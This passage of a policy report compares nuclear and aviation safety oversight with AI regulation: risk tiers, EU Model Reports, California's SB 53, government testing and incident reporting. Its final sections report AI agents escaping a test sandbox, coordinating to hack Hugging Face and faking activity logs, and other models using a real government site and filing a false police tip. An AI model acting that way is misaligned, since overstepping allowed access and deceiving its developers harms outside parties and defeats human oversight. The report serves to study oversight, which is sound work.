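That caution looks sensible, because in March the NRC adopted much larger cuts to inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in routine inspection hours at 38%, including cuts from 2025 and others that are still only proposed. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance, so a plant could be less likely to accumulate 20 findings even if its performance gets worse. The commissioners had already told staff to reconsider the thresholds for shared causes.

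The NRC justifies the cuts by the industry's good record. Of the 95 reactors, 90 were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. American plants have probably become safer, but when nearly every plant gets the top rating, the ratings are little help in identifying which plant is most likely to have the next serious problem. Davis-Besse had also looked good before its serious problem was discovered.

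The NRC also sets thresholds for its own work. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that 12 of the 17 metrics were green, two yellow and three red, including one for completing routine inspections. Staff attributed all three red results to a government shutdown and didn't consider them a sign of declining performance. They may well be right, but a power company with a red indicator would have to convince an inspector of its explanation.

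### Alert levels in aviation

Aviation has a simpler way to set thresholds. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, describes it in its *Safety Management Manual*. An airline or a national authority takes last year's monthly incident rates, works out their mean and standard deviation, and sets alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that an airline averaged 10 incidents per 100,000 flights with a standard deviation of 2. The alert levels would be:

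10 + 2 = 12

10 + 2 × 2 = 14

10 + 3 × 2 = 16

One month above 16, two consecutive months above 14, or three consecutive months above 12 triggers an alert. The rule can therefore catch both a sudden jump and a smaller increase that persists, which a single threshold cannot do. The rule also requires no model of how incidents lead to crashes.

The weakness of this method is that bad results make later thresholds more lenient. If the airline's rates had been more erratic last year, with a standard deviation of 4, the levels would be 14, 18 and 22. Three months in a row at 13 would trigger an alert under the original levels but not under these. An airline that gets slightly worse every year will also have a slightly higher mean each year, which raises its thresholds.

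The NRC objected to a similar method for much the same reason. Its staff considered setting the green/white threshold at two standard deviations above the average of all plants, but worried that the worst plants would push it up. If ten of 20 plants have one shutdown, nine have two, and one has 12, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.35, so the threshold is 6.7. If the worst plant has 22 shutdowns instead, the threshold rises to 11.5, although nothing has changed at the other 19. The 95% method gives a threshold of 2 in both cases, because it depends only on how many plants are above the line, not how far above it they are.

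The NRC avoided standard deviations when setting some thresholds, but it originally set the one for unplanned power changes at one standard deviation above the industry mean, which gave 8. It lowered that threshold to 6 in 2000 after looking at more data.

Either method might work for the rate of incidents involving AI models, once regulators have a few years of comparable data, but neither would work well for dangerous capabilities. Scores rise with almost every generation of models, so alerts based on past scores would go off constantly. A model can also be normal for its generation and still be dangerous. If 95% of frontier models could help a novice build a biological weapon, a 95% rule would rate all of those models green.

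### Risk tiers for AI models

AI developers instead use their own risk tiers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires each developer that signs up to write a framework setting out its tiers and the safeguards a model will need at each one. Each developer also has to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, which could give regulators some time to prepare.

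Measure 4.1 of the code covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers have to be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, though developers can also consider other factors, such as how often the model misbehaves. At least one tier has to be above the model's current level. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use other criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess it again.

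Developers must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. For example, if a tier begins at 60% on a hacking test, the developer might apply that tier's safeguards from 50%. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Ten points may be too few, since a change of settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points.

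In the nuclear system, companies supply most of the indicator data, while the NRC sets the thresholds, decides the response and checks whether the company has done enough to leave a column. Under the code, the developer sets the tiers, chooses the safeguards and judges whether they are enough. The EU AI Office receives the framework and can question the reasoning, but it doesn't start with a threshold of its own.

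There are decent reasons to let developers set their own thresholds. They know their models best, and a government threshold based on today's tests could be useless within a year. But two developers may set different thresholds for the same danger, and a company under commercial pressure can change its own. The code requires developers to log and explain each change to the framework. Frequent changes aren't necessarily a bad sign, since the NRC has often revised its manual too, but the NRC makes those revisions itself rather than leaving them to the power companies it regulates.

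OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity shows the strengths and weaknesses of the arrangement. The company wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra met it, although admitting to a dangerous capability was unlikely to help it commercially. Less than four weeks after first warning that Astra might be Critical, it also decided that its safeguards were good enough for a release. The American officials who reviewed the model had no published threshold to apply.

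The UK AI Security Institute published the results of its simulated attacks on 1 December, almost three months after the release. It said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the results supported the Critical rating. Both versions of Astra defeated a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into.

Those results don't show whether the models meet OpenAI's definition, which requires success against many real, hardened systems. The institute used one simulated network with nobody actively defending it, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. OpenAI had to judge how well success in a simulation predicts success against real systems, and it had to do so for its own product just before a launch. The NRC made a similar judgement when it set its thresholds for shutdowns, but it did so once, using plant models, before it knew which companies would be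 affected.

A regulator could borrow parts of the Action Matrix without copying its numbers. It could require a second, outside test whenever a developer's own results approach a top tier, and keep the extra safeguards in place until the outside tester agrees they are no longer needed. This would prevent a developer from leaving a tier simply by running a more favourable test.

### Should governments set a numerical limit?

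A government could go further and set a maximum level of risk, as Campos and colleagues recommend. The limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to choose tiers and safeguards that kept the risk below that limit.

The main argument for a common limit set by government is that a developer collects most of the profit from a risky model while everyone shares the risk, so the developer is poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. A common limit would also make companies easier to compare when their tiers are based on different tests. And only a government can take the total risk into account. If five developers each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000, and it rises with every new competitor. Developers have little reason to tighten their own limits when a rival enters the market.

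The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough. Suppose that a developer calculates the risk of a catastrophic attack by multiplying four things: how many people might attempt one, how likely they are to get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how likely the attack would then be to succeed. It gets 1 in 10,000. If each of the four could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the extreme cases are:

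10<sup>-4</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1 in 120

10<sup>-4</sup> / 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1 in 810,000

The errors would probably partly cancel out. If they are independent, a typical error would be closer to a factor of nine, which still gives a range from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 90,000. A developer that wanted to pass could choose slightly optimistic assumptions at each step, and a regulator would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

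Nuclear regulators have much better risk models than exist for AI, and even they use numerical risk limits cautiously. The NRC says regulators have no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk. It took its thresholds from guidelines on permanent changes to a plant's licence. These thresholds are set for the increase in a plant's risk, which is easier to estimate than its total risk. Where the NRC couldn't link an indicator to risk, it based the threshold on legal limits, normal performance or its staff's judgement.

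Davis-Besse partly supports each side. The risk estimate was so uncertain that GAO's consultants doubted its value, as critics of numerical limits would expect. But it was above the accepted level, so officials who had followed it would have shut the reactor down sooner. A poor estimate can still be useful when the risk is far too high, but it is little help in telling whether a developer is just above or below a limit.

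Governments should probably set the acceptable level of risk and require developers to explain how their tiers keep them within it. A risk estimate below the limit probably shouldn't be enough to allow a release, and capability tests and outside checks should also be able to block one. Governments should also decide in advance who may override the limit, and require whoever does so to publish their reasons at the time. GAO found that the NRC took more than a year to give its rationale for letting Davis-Besse keep running.

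## Regular reports on frontier models to governments

American nuclear plants all send the NRC the same set of figures every quarter, but what frontier AI developers send governments is less uniform. Governments get regular information about frontier models in three main ways: the EU has companies send a confidential Model Report on each covered model, California has them publish some of their evidence and file a smaller part privately, and government institutes in the United States and Britain test models themselves.

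| | EU Model Report | California's SB 53 | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government gets** | The company's case that the risks are acceptable, with the relevant test results | A safety framework, a report on each model, and summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Access to the model |
| **When** | By release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | By release; every three months for internal use, or on another reasonable schedule | Often before release |
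| **Who receives it** | The EU AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The US and UK institutes |
| **How much is public** | A summary, where that helps to assess or reduce risk | The framework and model reports, with redactions; not the internal-use summaries | Many UK results; the US review framework is unpublished |
| **Who measures** | The company and, usually, outside evaluators | The company, with outside evaluators if it chooses | Government staff |

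### The EU's Model Report

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Meta has not, and Kodama and Chen explain that it must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they manage risk.

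Under the European Commission's code, a Model Report has to include:

- A description of the model: how the company trained it, what it can do, how people use it (including to build or supervise other models) and what principles it should follow.
- A detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- An account of how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.
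- All test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- The safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures against theft.
- Any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.
- How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans.
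- Developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient.

The conditions that would void the justification are an unusual and useful part of the report. If a company considers its model safe to release because nobody else can run it without safeguards, one condition would be the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company would then have to update its report. But the company writes its own conditions, and a vague one would be hard to enforce. The AI Office should probably press for specific conditions when it first reads a report, before anyone has a reason to dispute whether one has been met.

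The code also requires the company to explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores and across model versions and test settings. The company must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to those of a fully elicited model. This information is much of what an official needs to interpret a score, and more than some public system cards provide.

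Five samples per test are enough to expose a badly run test but not to check a low failure rate. Suppose that a model refused half the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge, so that its low score says little about what it knows. The chance that at least one of five random samples shows a refusal is:

1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 97%

Now suppose that the model deceives its testers in 1% of trials and the company's automatic grader misses it. The chance that the samples include a case is:

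1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5%

If a model misbehaves in 1% of its responses, it would take about 300 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would usually have to do so to detect rare misbehaviour. The company draws the samples, so officials have to trust that it drew them at random.

### Deadlines and exceptions

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can't redact anything unless national security law requires it to. American developers, for example, might have to leave out results about nuclear weapons that US law treats as secret.

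A company can submit the report on the day it releases the model. The code doesn't require it to seek approval or to give officials time to read the report first. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim version without delay, but this only has to cover its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. Officials might therefore have the company's argument without most of the test results behind it for three weeks after the model's public release.

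The AI Office receives the company's safety framework, which sets out its risk tiers and procedures, a little earlier. The company has to approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the office an unredacted copy within five business days, so officials would get a new framework about a week before the model comes out at the latest.

A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe something has seriously undermined the report's justification. That could be a serious incident, a near miss, a new way of using the model, or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before it releases the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time". The company sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

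A company's most capable models also need an update at least every six months. It can skip this in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk the company has identified.

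A company that releases models quickly would usually report on a new model before a six-month update was due. OpenAI, for example, released three frontier models between July and November 2026. The six-month rule therefore matters more for a model that stays on the market for a long time while people find new uses for it.

The exception for similarly safe models is the riskiest of the three, because it also frees a company from hiring outside evaluators and publishing a summary. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the earlier model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it substantially riskier. The exception sensibly spares companies from writing a long report on a small, weak model, but poor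 elicitation could again let a dangerous model skip the fuller tests. The earlier model need not have had a Model Report if it was on the market before the code came out.

Someone also has to read all this. Suppose that ten companies each have two models among their most capable and update both reports every six months:

10 × 2 × 2 = 40 reports a year

That is more than three a month, before counting new models and updates after incidents. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they praised the UK institute for head-hunting experts and paying them far more than government usually does. They thought the AI Office's staff were excellent but few. In their view, the staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development.

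### Forecasts and monitoring after release

Companies' forecasts of when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far could help with that last problem. A forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to state its assumptions. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that these forecasts were a main topic at the third meeting of the taskforce in which the Commission and the signatories discuss how to apply the code. The Commission is also considering industry-wide forecasts that cover trends in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency.

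Industry-wide forecasts matter because the first company to reach a dangerous capability may be the one that counts. Suppose that six companies each give themselves a 15% chance of reaching it within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is:

1 − 0.85<sup>6</sup> ≈ 62%

The true figure would probably be lower, since companies tend to succeed or fail for similar reasons, but it could still be far above 15%. An official who read each forecast separately might see no urgency. The forecasts are hard to combine, however, because companies define their own tiers. One company's 15% might refer to helping novices with known viruses and another's to designing new ones. Forecasts of computing power would be easier to add up, though they are less informative about danger.

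The code also requires companies to monitor a model after release. They might collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, search malware and online forums for signs of misuse, or analyse logs in a way that protects privacy. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

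At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on real use can add to tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can add to those tests, but the code calls only for a description of how people use a model. It doesn't specify a measure of exposure, so the AI Office may be unable to turn counts of misuse into rates.

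The same meeting discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks, which cover cases where a company might proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. An official reading a Model Report should therefore check whether the company is arguing that its model is safe or only that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If every company made the second argument, the total risk could keep rising even if each was right about its own model.

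### California's public reports and private summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security, outside evaluators and the risks of using their models internally.

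The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

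The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the bill. That description is fair, because the law doesn't prescribe which tests to run, how to run them or how to express the results. One company could publish a hundred pages of scores and another a few paragraphs concluding that its model stayed below every threshold, and both might comply. The framework is legally binding, but the company writes it, so a company that promises less is required to do less.

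An advantage of publication over the EU's system is that rivals, academics and journalists can look for mistakes and gaps in the reports, as two Stanford researchers did with OpenAI's system card. Companies also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they act in good faith and the statement is reasonable at the time. However, they can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety if published. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

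Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Models used in-house can be more capable than any on the market. The EU's Model Report also describes how a company uses a model in its own research, but the report isn't due until the model goes on the market.

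This could be the most valuable filing under the law, but it is also the least defined. The office gets only a summary of the assessment, and the law doesn't set a minimum number of assessments. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the federal government, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. The summaries are exempt from public-records law, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know should see them. This secrecy probably makes companies more candid, but if the few people who read a summary miss something, nobody else is likely to catch it.

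### The first year, and the other states

SB 53's duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Early that year, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, said that the official reporting system did not yet exist and advised them to use temporary contact details. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal for incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments.

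Outsiders can't easily judge how well the filings are working. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that combines anonymous information about incidents, but the law doesn't require one for the internal-use summaries. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on basic questions such as how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how to sort information about incidents. Such questions are normal for a new law, but companies will mostly decide them on their own until the state does.

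California is already moving away from trusting companies to choose their own standards. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the law on voluntary verifiers, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405's author argued that a company can't be left to "grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

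Days later, Newsom ordered a group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield, to recommend stronger rules. Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also get more incident reports and the power to order an emergency shutdown. If adopted, baseline standards could require every company to measure the same things, which SB 53 does not do.

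New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is very similar to SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks and much faster incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois law, like the other two, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could probably use much the same documents in all three states. That keeps costs down, but the overlap limits how much additional information regulators get.

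AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI has argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". Transparency does seem a good place to start, but governments will learn more from it if they tell companies what to measure.

### Testing by governments

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of tests. It can also run the same test on every model in the same way, which neither the Model Report nor SB 53 ensures. The UK AI Security Institute knew that Astra was a real advance on GPT-5.6 Sol because it had tested both against the same simulated network, a direct comparison that two companies' own reports would rarely allow.

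Governments may also have information that companies don't. Most of a developer's staff can't see classified information about weapons, so the EU's code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the methods a developer can use. A government laboratory can test a model against the classified information itself, and it doesn't have to publish the questions.

Testers can learn more about a model if they also have access to a version with few safeguards. If they have only the public version and it gives no help with a weapon, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. With both versions, they can measure the model's ability and its protections separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had this kind of access for some of its assessments.

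An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. Officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, and a company that expects to need the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse such a request.

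Thirty days contains about 21 business days, and under the EU's code, at least 20 are appropriate for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations. So testers could just about finish if they had the full period and the final version of the model, and ran into no technical problems. If a test turned up something alarming on the last day, the testers would have no time to investigate it unless the company agreed to wait.

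Testing also leaves out much of what a Model Report contains. A tester learns what a model can do in a test, but not why the company thinks the risk is acceptable, how well it guards the weights, what it plans to build next or how millions of customers use the model. A test done before release also doesn't cover a version that the company ships two months later. Under a voluntary arrangement, officials can test only the models that companies offer them, which is most likely to be a problem with models that companies keep for internal use.

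The three systems would work better together. An official with a Model Report could pick out the claim the company's argument most depends on and ask a testing institute to check it. An institute that found a surprising capability could see from the report whether the company had found it too. The EU is closest to combining them, because it can request access to models as well as receive reports on them. In the United States, state law governs the detailed public reports, while the federal government does the testing.

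### The lack of common metrics

None of the reporting rules requires companies to give the same figures. The EU's code says that companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it lets them do so in numbers, in words or in a mixture. Imagine that three companies report the risk of a major cyberattack like this:

- Company A: "moderate".
- Company B: "probability: unlikely; impact: high".
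- Company C: a 1–5% chance of €100 million to €1 billion in damage.

Nobody could tell from these estimates which model is the most dangerous. Even Company C's estimate implies expected damage anywhere from €1 million (1% of €100 million) to €50 million (5% of €1 billion). It is the only estimate that anyone could later show to be wrong. It also looks the most alarming because it contains numbers, so a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions would have a reason to write "moderate" instead.

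The EU had decent reasons for allowing this. Some risks, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion, are very hard to express in numbers, and requiring them could produce figures that look more precise than they are. But the AI Office could ask companies for a number when they have one, and otherwise for the evidence behind the word.

In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Its analysis of the first 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), found that organisations used a wide variety of methods to assess risk. Larger technology companies tended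 to have more thorough practices, and the use of tools for labelling AI-generated content was still limited. The answers mostly describe procedures, so readers can use them to see which organisations have a policy on something, but not to tell whose models are safer.

Few governments can fill the gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The assessment used only public information, so a country that tests models in secret may be better prepared than it looks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable".

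Besides standard descriptions of companies' own tests, a realistic first step would be for the institutes to run the same small set of private tests on every frontier model to compare them, replacing each test once models master it. The institutes could start with the companies that already give them access, but a company that expected to do badly would be the least likely to join unless a law required it.

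## Reports of incidents and near misses

Officials read a Model Report to learn what a company expects its model to do, and an incident report to learn what the model did. But before anyone outside the company can learn from an incident, somebody has to notice it, decide that the rules cover it, report it, work out why it happened and pass on the lesson. Information can be lost at every stage. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own through software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

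### Detection

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards and supposedly no internet access. The agents got onto the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to the test. They coordinated on an improvised message board, which about 1,200 agents found, and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reports. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

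| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload the server |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
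| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen warning signs about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who dealt with the overloaded server in July didn't know about the message board or what it meant, and testing resumed after some repairs. These leaders might have prevented the breach if the team that saw the activity in May had reported it to them as a near miss.

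Anthropic had also missed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. It found them by going back through more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

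The EU's code of practice tries to improve detection by requiring companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses where they can report problems. This helps less with models that anyone can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain, because the original developer may never see what goes wrong.

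### Classification

People disagree about what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and used the word for events that caused harm or could have done. The laws are narrower. As DLA Piper (2025) explains, a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

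- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The list doesn't mention hacking, although the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

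- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The bar for a catastrophe is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

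At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of reportable incident could have applied. That decision looks debatable, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

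Officials could have counted the breach under the fourth kind only if they had also decided that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law gives no way to measure that.

The legislature had made this outcome more likely. An amendment listed in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which removed many near misses. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, but the breach was not a routine incident.

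A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the EU of the breach, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx cites a Commission official who thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, already had customers. If a breach involved only an internal model, it would probably be less clear whether the company had to report it.

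It isn't clear which incidents OpenAI has reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents allegedly tried to exploit in May. OpenAI says the agents used it for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Euractiv also says OpenAI didn't report the German wiki incident. But Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* says it did, citing a Commission spokesman. Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією* quotes him confirming "an incident report" when asked about the wiki, but he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check which incidents OpenAI reported because the reports are confidential.

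### The first report

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which differ from California's:

| What the model led to | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it amounts to a catastrophe |
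| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it causes death or injury |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if stolen weights or loss of control caused it |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, for injuries from the same causes |
| Deception of the developer that shows higher catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days |

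If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California also requires the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its deadline for a cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies informed them before going public, so OpenAI seems to have met the deadline easily. But it made the connection nine days after the breach. Counting from discovery is fair to a company that had no way of knowing sooner, but it also gives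 a company with poor monitoring more time to report.

Under the code, the first report must cover seven things, as far as the company knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The company must later add an analysis of the root causes, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also add any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office learns about near misses mainly through reports on more serious incidents. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

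California asks for much less: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Companies may amend a report but don't have to. Neither system collects data on exposure, such as how much the model was used, so officials can't calculate an incident rate from the reports alone.

### The federal demands of October 2026

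CNA explained in September that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws apply in some cases, such as the requirement that public companies disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

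In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it then put Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing a process. Nobody has explained what would happen to a company that refused. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

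NIST and two security agencies also published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker directed the agent. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify as a control incident, and the activity that OpenAI's team saw in May probably would too.

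Some of the cases that Anthropic disclosed that month would too. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August, Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a two-month delay, although most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

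Neither case seems to meet California's definition or to have caused the kind of harm the AI Act lists. Both are still worth reporting, because a model that treats a real government website as a substitute for a practice page could do much more damage on a different website.

### Investigation and shared lessons

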